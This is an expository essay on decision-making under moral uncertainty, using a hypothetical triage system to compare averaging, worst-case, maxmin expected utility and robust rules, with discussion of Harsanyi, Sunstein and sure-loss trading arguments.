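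There are also positive reasons for hedging. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Jane would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally. She is fairly confident, but not certain, that animal welfare has no moral value. Choosing the foie gras would be a mistake of some kind, since it might be worse and can't be better. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, derives the same conclusion from a general view that being rational means responding to one's own beliefs about what is worth choosing, including uncertain moral beliefs.

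*Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) presents a counterexample meant to defeat the rule of maximising expected moral value, along with a larger family of rules. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) replies that the argument relies on a dominance principle, which someone unsure how risk-averse morality requires her to be shouldn't find plausible. This reply may well answer the counterexample, but it doesn't address Nissan-Rozen's diagnosis that hedging falsely assumes moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories. Hedden's most damaging objection is about the same assumption.

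### Units and levels

Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. On one theory, the value of a world is its total happiness, and on another it is the average. Hedden calculates that an agent that puts the total and the average directly into the averaging rule will support the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% sure that the average theory is right. Multiplying the average by some large number would fix this case, but neither theory determines the number.

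Interpretations of harm have the same problem, and it applies to both rules. In the triage example, changing the harm scores while holding the credences fixed affects the choices as follows.

| Change to the harm scores | Averaging rule picks | Worst-case rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | A (treat) | B (wait) |
| Consent column multiplied by 2.5 | C (partial) | B |
| Consent column multiplied by 0.3 | A | A |
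| 20 added to every score in the worse-off column | A | C |
| Every score in the table squared | C | B |

Multiplying the consent column by a number s changes its unit. The means become 6 + 9s for A, 27 for B and 19.5 + 2.5s for C, so the averaging rule picks A until s reaches about 2.08, then C until s reaches 3, and then B. We saw the same switches earlier when raising the credence in the consent interpretation, because multiplying a column by s has the same effect as multiplying the odds on that interpretation by s. Somebody who saw only the system's choices couldn't tell whether it rated consent violations as very bad but probably not harms, or as mildly bad and probably harms.

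The worst-case rule picks B for any s above one third. Below that, A's highest score falls under 30, so the rule picks A.

Adding 20 to every score in the worse-off column leaves the differences between those scores unchanged. The scores would rise this way if the baseline were the patient's health before her injury and even prompt care left her 20 points short of it. Every mean rises by 12, so the averaging rule still picks A. The worst-case rule switches from B to C, because B's highest score is now 50 and C's is 45. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) use the term "bonus invariance" for the property that adding a constant to one column never changes a rule's recommendation. Of these two rules, only the averaging rule has this property.

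Squaring every score in the table keeps the scores in the same order but widens the gaps between the high ones. The worst-case rule makes the same choice as before because it uses only the order, but the averaging rule switches to C because it also uses the size of the gaps.

The averaging rule needs comparable units. The agent has to know whether 30 extra points of one kind of harm are as bad as 30 extra points of another, but it doesn't matter where each scale has its zero. The worst-case rule needs comparable levels, so the agent has to know whether the 90 for ignoring consent is worse than the 30 for making the patient wait. An agent could know either without the other. MacAskill and colleagues classify decisions by which of these comparisons are possible, but leave aside those where only levels are comparable, which are the decisions where an agent could use the worst-case rule but not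 averaging.

Sometimes theories are similar enough to supply a common unit. MacAskill and Ord compare utilitarianism with a version that differs only in giving Richard Nixon's welfare no value. The two agree about everyone else, which makes it easy to put them on a common scale. Two worse-off interpretations with slightly different baselines would be just as easy to compare. The worse-off and consent interpretations are much less alike. The natural remedy is to find an act that is harmful on both and give it the same score, but the result depends on the act chosen. Breaking a woman's leg or pricking her finger against her will is harmful on both interpretations. If the consent interpretation counts only whether she agreed, using the broken leg as the common point makes any violation of consent as bad as a broken leg, while using the finger makes it as bad as a pinprick. Hedden finds the same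 problem with total and average happiness. They agree about worlds with one inhabitant and about how much better one two-person world is than another, but the two cases give incompatible exchange rates.

Another proposal is for the agent to have credences directly about how choiceworthy each option really is, rather than about theories. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* credits this approach to Carr and favours it. The triage system would give a 0.1 credence to treatment doing 90 points of harm, without attributing the 90 to any interpretation. This avoids comparing theories, but someone still has to decide that the figure is 90 and not 40, and it's hard to see how to do that without the comparison.

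An interpretation that ranks the options without measuring how much worse one is than another can't be included in an average. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* doubts that any sensible moral view gives only a ranking. Giving $4,999 to a malaria charity is a little worse than giving $5,000, bombing a school is a lot worse than either, and a view that can't distinguish "a little worse" from "a lot worse" is absurd.

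### Forcing the columns onto one scale

If the interpretations don't share a scale, the designers can impose one. Range normalisation rescales the harm scores under each interpretation so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1.

| Option | Worse-off (0.6) | Bad-state (0.3) | Consent (0.1) | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full treatment now | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B: wait and ask | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
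| C: partial treatment now | 0.33 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 1 |

The averaging rule still favors A. The worst-case rule ties all the options, because each is the worst under some interpretation and so has a maximum of 1.

Variance normalisation instead rescales the columns so that they all have the same variance, the average squared distance of a column's scores from its mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer it. In the triage example this means dividing each column by its standard deviation (about 12.5, 10.3 and 37.9), and the averaging rule again picks A. But variance normalisation fixes only the units. It doesn't determine where the zeros should go, and the worst-case rule's choice depends on them. If the zeros stay where they were, the maxima are about 2.4 for A, 2.9 for B and 4.4 for C, so the worst-case rule picks A. If each column's zero moves to its mean, the maxima are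 1.36, 1.34 and 1.30, so the rule picks C.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these methods by a "principle of equal say", roughly that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on what the agent does. Range normalisation does badly by this standard when one theory sorts nearly everything into two categories. They imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Equalising the ranges makes a single lie as bad as that outcome, so she mustn't lie even to a murderer at her door. A consent interpretation that checks only whether the patient agreed also sorts outcomes into two categories. Variance normalisation gives such a theory less weight because its scores are so spread out.

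The principle itself is open to doubt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If most decisions matter little under the consent interpretation, rescaling its scores to give it equal influence misrepresents how much they matter.

Giving interpretations equal influence may still help defend against people with a stake in the outcome. Someone who can add an interpretation to the system's list could multiply that interpretation's scores by a thousand, but any of these methods would undo the multiplication. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that, in certain circumstances, variance normalisation also resists some strategic distortion.

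The triage calculations so far normalise over the three options at hand, which is simple but leads to inconsistency. When there are only two options, both methods make the gap between the options the same size under every interpretation, so the option with more credence behind it wins. This causes trouble in an example that MacAskill and Ord use against a different rule. Ursula splits her credence almost evenly between three theories. Two of them favour B over A, two favour C over B, and two favour A′ over C, so she moves from A to B to C to A′. But all three theories rank A′ below A, so she ends up with an option she is certain is worse than the one she started with.

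Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid such cycles by normalising over all the options the agent might ever face, weighting each by the probability, before any evidence, that the agent would face it. They concede that this is hard to use, but say they are looking for the correct standard for decisions, which needn't be a practical procedure. A triage system needs a practical procedure, so its designers would have to estimate the spread of each kind of harm over every patient and treatment it might encounter.

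### Splitting an interpretation in two

Designers who distrust their credences might give every interpretation the same weight. In the original triage table, that gives means of about 37 for full treatment, 20 for waiting and 27 for partial treatment, so the system waits. Suppose the worse-off interpretation turns out to have two versions that differ only in their score for waiting, which is 30 on one and 32 on the other. With four interpretations weighted equally, the means are 27.5 for full treatment, 23 for waiting and 22.5 for partial treatment, so the system switches to partial treatment. If there were five versions instead of two, it would choose full treatment. The worst-case rule's choice stays the same, since the split only raises the highest score for waiting from 30 to 32.

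Splitting an interpretation in two doesn't trouble the averaging rule either, provided that the credences are set first. The two versions then share the 0.6, and the means hardly change. Splitting distorts the average only when the weights depend on how many interpretations are listed. It is a bigger problem for the rule of following one's favourite theory, because dividing the credence can change which theory is the favourite. In another of MacAskill and Ord's examples, an agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival view, then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different forms and gives each 30%. The rival view becomes the favourite, even though the agent has learned nothing that supports it.

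This sensitivity is a standard reason for rejecting equal weights when the agent has no credences to go on. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that the objection would also rule out every plausible alternative. Suppose higher numbers are better, and one option yields 2 in the first state of the world and 1 in the second, while another yields 1 and 2. By symmetry, the agent should be indifferent between them. If the second state is split into two copies, the options yield (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If splitting makes no difference, the agent should still be indifferent. Now suppose a third option yields (2, 2, 1). It has the same values as the second in a different order, so the agent should be indifferent between those two, and therefore between the third and the first. But the third option is better than the first in one state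 and never worse, so the agent should prefer it.

The worst-case rule avoids the splitting problem by accepting that last result. It ranks (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) equally, because both have a worst payoff of 1. Likewise, if the triage system could wait and also give painkillers that cut the bad-state score from 30 to 10, the worst-case rule would rank this no higher than waiting alone, because both would score 30 on the worse-off interpretation. Breaking such ties by comparing the next-worst scores would favor giving the painkillers, but Gustafsson notes that such a rule is again sensitive to splitting.

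## How does the worst-case rule work, and what justifies it?

The worst-case rule described so far ignores credences entirely, but it is the extreme member of a family of rules, called maxmin expected utility, most of which use them. Applied to harms, these rules choose the option whose highest mean harm over a credal set (a set of probability distributions) is lowest. This amounts to averaging when the set contains a single distribution, and to the pure worst-case rule when it contains every distribution.

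### The axioms

The standard justification comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. (A journal published the paper in 1989, and economists usually cite it by that date.) In their framework, an option assigns a result to each possible state of the world, and a result can be a lottery with known odds. Mixing two options half and half means giving, in each state, an even chance of either option's result. They assume that

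- the agent can compare any two options, and its preferences are transitive;
- no option is so good or so bad that even the slightest known chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity);
- if one option's result is at least as good as another's in every state, the agent likes it at least as much (monotonicity);
- mixing two options with the same sure result, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers (certainty independence);
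- if the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either (uncertainty aversion).

They prove that such an agent has a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions, and that it ranks each option f by

the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected value of u(f) under P.

Conversely, any agent that ranks options this way satisfies the conditions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its preferences determine C uniquely.

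The usual independence axiom says that mixing two options with any third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one an agent prefers, and it leads to averaging. Certainty independence is weaker because it requires this only when the third option is a sure result. In the earlier example with two interpretations, treating scores 0 and 60 and waiting scores 60 and 0, so a worst-case agent is indifferent between them. If each is mixed half and half with waiting, treating becomes 30 under both interpretations while waiting is unchanged, and the agent now prefers the treating mixture. The usual axiom forbids this change. But waiting does little harm exactly where treating does a lot, so an agent that dislikes ambiguity has a reason to mix them as a hedge. Mixing with a sure result provides no such hedge. A sure 40, for example, gives 20 and 50 for treating and 50 and 20 for waiting,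 and the agent is still indifferent.

In the proof, certainty independence implies that adding the same amount to an option's utility in every state raises its value by that amount. Uncertainty aversion then implies that a mixture of options is worth at least the corresponding average of their values. From these two properties, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that for each option there is a distribution under which its expected utility equals its value, and every other option's expected utility is at least as high as that other option's value. These distributions make up the set C.

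Adding 20 to every score in the triage table raises every option's worst score by 20, so the worst-case rule ranks the options as before. Certainty independence applies to this change but not to adding 20 to a single column, which earlier switched the rule's choice from waiting to partial treatment.

The theorem gives the rule only limited support. Uncertainty aversion is an assumption, and someone who likes unknown odds will reject it. The theorem also places no limits on C, so an agent with good evidence can use a needlessly wide set and still satisfy every axiom. It does show that an agent can want to hedge and still have orderly preferences, and that for such an agent the rule's form isn't arbitrary.

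### Interpretations as states of the world

We can apply this to harm by treating each interpretation, and so each of the three columns in the triage table, as a state of the world. A credal set is then a collection of possible weights for the columns. Mean harm changes linearly with the weights, so its highest value always occurs at a corner of the set, and the rule is easy to compute when the set has few corners.

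This kind of model doesn't fit the problem perfectly. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, states two assumptions that such models usually make. The first is that the agent's choice doesn't affect which state is true. That seems safe here, since treating a patient doesn't change what "harm" means. The second is that gains are on a fixed utility scale that is the same in every state. In an ordinary problem the result differs between states, as when a patient lives in one and dies in another. In the triage table the result is the same in every column, and only its evaluation differs. So the "result" has to be something like "90 points of harm", which already assumes a common scale that nobody has shown to exist.

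A branch of operations research keeps the results fixed and varies the utility function instead. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) traces the idea to Maccheroni, who used the worst expected utility to model a cautious decision maker who has no clear evaluation of the outcomes. The 2022 paper treats the utility function as random, with an unknown distribution, and uses the worst distribution from a set. The triage problem is very close to this, with interpretations of harm as the candidate utility functions. Varying the utility function describes the problem more naturally, but comparing values across the candidates still requires a common scale.

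### Distrusting the credences a little

A simple credal set starts from the designers' credences and allows a share ε of belief to go anywhere. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. Every distribution in the set has the form (1 − ε)p + εq, where p is the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and q is any distribution at all. The worst q puts everything on the interpretation under which the option does most harm, so

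worst expected harm = (1 − ε) × mean + ε × maximum.

This comes to 15 + 75ε for full treatment, 27 + 3ε for waiting and 22 + 23ε for partial treatment.

| ε | A: full treatment | B: wait | C: partial treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 15 | 27 | 22 | A |
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 27.3 | 24.3 | A |
| 0.2 | 30 | 27.6 | 26.6 | C |
| 0.3 | 37.5 | 27.9 | 28.9 | B |
| 1 (pure worst case) | 90 | 30 | 45 | B |

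The system treats the patient fully when ε is below about 0.135, treats her partially when ε is between that value and 0.25, and waits when ε is higher. Ellsberg's formula for scoring bets has the same form, with ρ in place of 1 − ε.

The original credences matter again, and the system no longer has to treat them as exact. But the designers now have to choose ε, and it's hard to see what would justify choosing 0.1 over 0.15, though the first leads to full treatment and the second to partial treatment. A small ε also doesn't protect against far-fetched interpretations. Suppose someone adds an interpretation with zero credence that scores full treatment at 10,000 and the other options at 0. Even with ε at 0.01, the worst expected harm of full treatment jumps to about 115, and the system stops choosing it. The designers therefore have to justify the size of the set and the list of candidate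 interpretations separately.

### Robust optimization

Engineers and planners face a similar problem when they don't know the demand on a power grid or the strength of a beam. In robust optimization, they specify an uncertainty set, the set of values they want to guard against, and choose the plan that does best in the worst case within it. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) contrasts this with a distributional version, in which the planner has partial information about the probabilities and minimises expected loss under the worst distribution in a set. The pure worst-case rule is robust optimization with the interpretations of "harm" as the uncertainty set, and ε-contamination is an example of the distributional version.

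Uncertainty sets often include a budget that limits how much can go wrong at once. Suppose a hospital has ten wards, and on a bad night any of them might need five extra nurses. Preparing for all ten to be short at once takes 50 nurses in reserve. If the planners assume that at most three wards will be short on the same night, they need only 15 to cover the worst case.

In the triage example, ε limits the error in the credences. The exact form of this limit makes little difference here. ε-contamination takes the share ε from all three interpretations in proportion to their credences. If a pessimist could instead take it from any interpretation, the worst expected harm would be 15 + 90ε for full treatment and 22 + 35ε for partial treatment (as long as ε is at most 0.6), while for waiting it would rise to 30 and stay there. The system would switch to partial treatment at about 0.127 instead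 of 0.135, and to waiting at about 0.229 instead of 0.25.

This protection can increase expected harm. If the credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are right, a system that waits does 12 points more expected harm than one that treats. Whether the protection justifies that extra harm depends on how wrong the credences could be. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) studies the same trade-off in a simulated decision problem. It compares a rule that takes the estimated probabilities as correct with two robust rules that allow for errors in them, at confidence levels of 0.50 and 0.95. The first rule did best when the estimates were right, as it had to, but it also did best when they were moderately wrong. On the study's scale of misspecification, the 0.50 rule outperformed it only above 0.2, and the 0.95 rule only at about 0.5. These thresholds are specific to that model, but they count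 against the idea that any doubt about the probabilities justifies caution.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, covers the statistical guarantees that different sets of distributions provide. With enough past data, a planner can choose a set that very probably contains the true distribution. Designers who are unsure what "harm" means have no comparable data, so they can use the same mathematics but without these guarantees.

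### Does tossing a coin help?

A worst-case triage system can apparently do better than always waiting by leaving the decision to chance. Suppose it treats the patient fully with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.7. The expected harm is then 21 under the worse-off interpretation and 27 under both the bad-state and consent interpretations. The worst case is 27, compared with 30 for always waiting.

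No other mixture has a highest expected harm below 27. If the three interpretations are weighted 0, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean harm is 27 for full treatment, 27 for waiting and 43 for partial treatment, so every mixture has a mean of at least 27. A mixture's highest expected harm can't be lower than its weighted mean, so it is also at least 27. Decision theorists call these weights the least favourable. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that with finitely many options and interpretations, the best mixture's highest expected harm always equals the lowest mean harm under the least favourable weights.

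The theorem implies that a worst-case agent that can randomise always ends up with a choice that some averaging agent could also make. An agent that can't randomise may not. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. Without randomising, the worst-case choice is a sure gain of 2.35, which isn't the best option for any single probability in that range. If the agent can randomise, it can take a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails with probability 0.8, and one that pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails with probability 0.2. It then expects 2.4 however the coin lands, so it prefers this mix to the sure gain.

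The least favourable weights aren't beliefs, though. They assign zero weight to the worse-off interpretation, which the triage system rates as the most likely. They also depend on which options are available, and no sensible opinion about the meaning of "harm" would. If the hospital can't offer full treatment, for example, they assign zero weight to the consent interpretation.

Whether the coin toss reduces harm at all is also debatable, because the hedge, as with Raiffa's coin, lasts only until the coin lands. In the axioms' mixtures, by contrast, the randomization happens after the state is settled. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, proposes a formula that gives weight δ to the value of the whole gamble before the toss and 1 − δ to the average value of the options it might lead to. For the triage mixture, the value before the toss is 27 and the average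 is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48. Mixing treatment with waiting therefore beats waiting alone only if δ is above 6/7, which puts almost all the weight on the value before the toss.

People differ about this. In an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler that Saito reports, 17 of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects didn't care about a coin toss made beforehand, and the rest were divided between liking and disliking it. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, defend disliking it. Someone who knows nothing about the weather in Athens or Beijing could bet on the temperature in one city, or toss a coin to decide which city to bet on. If she tosses the coin, she has to think about both cities, and her bet is ambiguous whichever way it lands.

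Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, propose that the effect of randomising depends on how the unknown probabilities are determined. This seems the most useful approach for an agent worried about exploitation. An opponent who can choose which of the three interpretations counts can't push the expected harm above 27 if he must choose before the coin toss, but he can get 48 if he chooses after seeing the result. So randomising is a defence against an opponent who can predict the system's rule but not the result of the toss.

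Without an opponent, the strongest case for mixing involves many patients. Suppose the system sees 100 identical patients and harms to different people add up. Treating 30 and making 70 wait causes 2,700 points of harm at worst, compared with 3,000 if all of them wait. This reduction is in the total harm, so it doesn't disappear when a coin lands. A system that applies the worst-case rule to each patient separately misses this reduction. It judges treatment by one interpretation of harm and waiting by another, although the same interpretation is presumably right for all 100 patients. But mixing would mean that the hospital treats identical patients differently and has to explain to 30 people why it didn't wait for their consent.

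### Caution about the odds and caution about the stakes

A person may give extra weight to bad cases for either of two reasons. She may distrust her probabilities, which is a reason for ambiguity aversion. Or she may think that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are exact, which the philosopher Lara Buchak calls risk avoidance. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) treats these attitudes as independent.

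Her example is a trip to the beach with a utility of 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it's warm and 6 if it's hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. You can calculate the expected utility in steps. You get at least 2 for certain, 1 more with probability 0.8, and another 3 with probability 0.4, for a total of 4. A risk-avoidant person shrinks the probabilities of the improvements. If she squares them, the total is 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. An ambiguity-averse person instead considers several sets of probabilities and gives more weight to the one with the lowest expected utility.

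A risk-avoidant triage system would keep its credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring the probabilities gives risk-weighted harms of about 26 for full treatment and just under 30 for each of the other options, so the system treats the patient. Cubing them gives about 30 for waiting and 35 for each of the other options, so it waits. Multiplying every probability below 1 by the same factor, 1 − ε, reproduces the ε-contamination formula exactly. Somebody watching the system's choices in this example couldn't tell whether its designers doubted their credences or trusted them and cared more about the worst case.

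The difference shows up when the designers learn more. Suppose they find convincing evidence that the right credence in the consent interpretation is 0.1. Designers who were cautious only because they distrusted that number should now let the system treat the patient. If they still want it to wait, their reason is risk avoidance. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for two well-known worst-case principles, the Precautionary Principle and John Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the worst-off. Ambiguity seems the more natural foundation for interpretations of harm, because the usual complaint is that nobody can defend the credences, but it justifies only as much caution as the remaining doubt about those credences warrants.

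### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known attack on maximin is by Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*. Rawls had argued that people choosing principles for their society, without knowing their place in it, would use maximin. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York who is offered a dull, badly paid job nearby and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so under maximin she must take the nearby job, however safe the flight and however much better the Chicago job. Someone who lived by this rule could never cross a street. Harsanyi thinks it extremely irrational for behaviour to depend wholly on possible disasters, however unlikely they are.

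The pure worst-case rule cannot avoid this objection. The triage system still waits even if the credence in the consent interpretation falls from 0.1 to one in a million. Maxmin expected utility can avoid it because the traveller knows something about the odds. If every distribution in her credal set puts the chance of a crash at no more than one in a million, she takes the Chicago job unless she thinks dying would be around a million times worse than missing out on it. The objection therefore rules out using the widest possible credal set when the agent has information that would narrow it.

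Harsanyi's other examples are about Rawls's principle for society. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, an otherwise healthy person and someone who will soon die of cancer. Under the principle, the doctor gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though it would do the other patient much more good. Rawls can reply that each person has a claim to be treated as an end and that nobody should be sacrificed for a larger total benefit. Harsanyi finds this reply forced, and in any case it doesn't apply to interpretations of harm, which aren't people. Overruling the consent interpretation, for example, doesn't by itself wrong anyone.

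### When ignorance might justify maximin

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is nearly as harsh about maximin in regulation. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he calls it "a terrible idea" in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he makes an exception for some cases where nobody can assign probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines that exception. It starts from Rawls's own conditions for using the rule, which are that the chooser can't estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options intolerable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of a choice between an option that leads to $100 or being shot and one that leads to $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second.

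Some economists object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, since only an infinitely risk-averse person would refuse every gamble on improving the worst case. Sunstein replies that the objection presupposes probabilities, and the chooser has none. His reply works if the reason for caution is ambiguity. It wouldn't help someone who defends the pure rule as a way to avoid risk, because she would have to give no weight to any uncertain improvement.

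Milton Friedman, following Savage, denied that anyone is ever without probabilities, because we can treat people as if they assigned one to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that a probability inferred from someone's choices may be unreliable, since one could also infer probabilities from the choices his dogs make. He quotes Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be pressed into giving the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though no one would act on it. The triage system's 0.1 may be a number of this kind. But Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that people can usually give at least a range. A range calls for a limited credal set rather than the pure worst-case rule.

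The most serious objection, for harm at least, is that the argument is trivial. If avoiding a catastrophe requires giving up almost nothing, any sensible rule will favour avoiding it. Suppose the patient's injury is minor, so that waiting scores 5, 5 and 0. Rawls's conditions then hold reasonably well, because treating her at once gains little and risks a score of 90. But the mean harm is 4.5 for waiting and 15 for full treatment, so the averaging rule also favours waiting. Harsanyi had made the same point more generally, arguing that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only where it does about as well as maximising expected utility.

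Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we would give up by following maximin. People can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities. He also warns that a society that spends its resources on removing every uncertain catastrophe may have none left to deal with extremely bad outcomes that are 90% likely. In the original triage table, treating at its worst does 60 points more harm than waiting at its worst, which favours waiting. But under the worse-off interpretation, waiting does 30 points of harm that prompt treatment would avoid, so Rawls's condition about gains isn't met. An averaging system would wait only if its credence in the consent interpretation were at least 0.25. Anyone who wants the system to wait because of the ambiguity therefore has to show that a credence of roughly that size is reasonable, using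 an argument that the worst-case rule can't provide.

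## Can a trader exploit an agent that dislikes ambiguity?

An agent with a credal set can leave the odds imprecise. The usual complaint is that it will then make a series of choices that look sensible individually but foolish together. The best-known example comes from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010). A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Giving a range such as 10% to 80% for the chance that the next object is toothpaste seems more honest than giving a figure of exactly 54%.

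Suppose an agent's credence in some proposition H covers that range, and someone offers it two bets in quick succession.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

If the probability of H is p, the expected value is 15 − 25p for A and 25p − 10 for B. The lowest expected values are −$5 for A (when p is 0.8) and −$7.50 for B (when p is 0.1), so an agent that judges each bet by its lowest expected value rejects both. But accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. An agent with a single credence never rejects both, because it accepts A if its credence is below 0.6 and B if its credence is above 0.4. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has precise credences.

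An agent that rejects both bets misses a certain gain of $5, but it still has what it started with. The person offering the bets would have lost that $5 if the agent had accepted both, so he isn't exploiting the agent.

It's also unclear whether maxmin expected utility leads to this result. Elga lists it among the rules that allow an agent to reject both bets, which is true if the agent judges each bet as though it were the only one. But if the agent already holds A, its worst expected value is −$5, and adding B guarantees it $5, so it accepts B. If the agent knows that B will be offered, as Elga stipulates, it can work this out in advance and accept A too.

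The example is more damaging to permissive rules, which let an agent choose any option that no other option beats under every distribution in its set. These rules allow the agent to turn down both bets. One repair is to have the agent bet according to the midpoint of its range, here 45%. It then accepts both bets, but it must also value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga sees no point in refusing to give a precise credence if you have to bet as though you had one. Another repair is to say that acting narrows the range, so an agent that rejects A then has a credence of 60% to 80% and accepts B. Elga objects that putting on a rain poncho would then make you confident of rain.

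Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that an agent with imprecise credences can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's case.

### A sure loss

The agent does lose money in a different sequence of trades. Suppose a hospital board will rule on which of three interpretations of "harm" its triage system should use. The system has a credence of 1/3 in interpretation 1 and a combined credence of 2/3 in interpretations 2 and 3, but the split between those two is unknown, as it is for two of the colours in Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. The board will first announce whether it has excluded interpretation 3 and give its full ruling later.

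1. The system holds a bet that pays $90 if the board chooses interpretation 1 or 3. The chance of winning could be as low as 1/3, so the system values the bet at $30.
2. A trader offers to swap this for a bet that pays $90 on interpretation 2 or 3, for a fee of $9. The chance of winning is exactly 2/3, so the new bet is worth $60, and the system accepts.
3. If the board excludes interpretation 3, the system updates each distribution in its credal set separately. Its credence in interpretation 1 now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and its credence in interpretation 2 from 0 to 2/3. The bet it holds is worth $0 at worst and its old bet is worth $30, so it pays another $9 to swap back.

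If the board chooses interpretation 3 instead, both bets pay $90 and there is no second trade.

| | Board chooses 1 | Board chooses 2 | Board chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System refuses to trade | $90 | $0 | $90 |
| System trades | $72 | −$18 | $81 |

Trading leaves the system worse off in every column. The trader needs to know only the system's rule and credal set, and nothing about the board. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give a version of this with a single fee in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier draft of their critique. They say that an agent who ends up this way should be very embarrassed. A hospital could lose out in the same way without any trader, losing staff time instead of fees if it prepares for one treatment, cancels it and prepares for another.

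As with the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem, no single distribution supports both trades, because ruling out interpretation 3 can't change which of the other two is more likely. The system makes both trades because it guards against a different distribution each time, first one in which interpretation 3 has zero probability and then one in which interpretation 2 does.

### When averaging is safe

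An averaging agent accepts a trade only if the expected gain is at least zero. If it uses one probability distribution throughout and updates it by Bayes' rule, the expected gain of a series of such trades, calculated at the start, is also at least zero. A series that loses money whatever happens has a negative expected gain, so the agent will never accept every trade in it.

This protection has conditions. The agent has to value money linearly, or else judge each trade together with everything it already holds. The trader's offers mustn't depend on facts that the agent doesn't know, unless the agent treats the offers themselves as evidence. Otherwise a trader who has seen the ruling could always sell it a bet on one of the losing interpretations. (A trader who can predict the agent's own choices raises a further problem, which infra-Bayesianism takes up.)

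When the bets concern interpretations of harm, the weights and the scale also have to stay fixed. In the earlier example, the triage system that weights every listed interpretation equally switched from waiting to partial treatment when the worse-off interpretation was split into two versions, and it would switch back if they were merged. Someone who controls the wording of the list could charge for each switch. Rescaling the scores for every set of options is also risky, because it can lead an agent in a circle to an option that it considers worse on every theory.

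An averaging agent that meets all these conditions could still have absurd credences. Avoiding a sure loss requires only that its credences be consistent with each other, so an agent with 0.99 credence in the consent interpretation is as safe from the trader as one with 0.1.

### Paying not to know

Evidence is free if getting it costs nothing and doesn't change how good any outcome is. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. If the evidence might change its choice, it expects to do better. Bradley and Steele (2016) explain why in *Can free evidence be bad?*. Without the evidence, the agent has to pick one option for all cases, so the most it can expect is the highest average among the options. With the evidence, it can pick the best option in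 each case, and the average of those results is never lower.

For example, suppose one urn holds only black marbles and another only white, and a fair coin flip determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it's white. Taking the bet without knowing the urn is worth 1 on average. Someone who learns the urn first can decline the bet when the marble will be white, which raises the average to 1.5.

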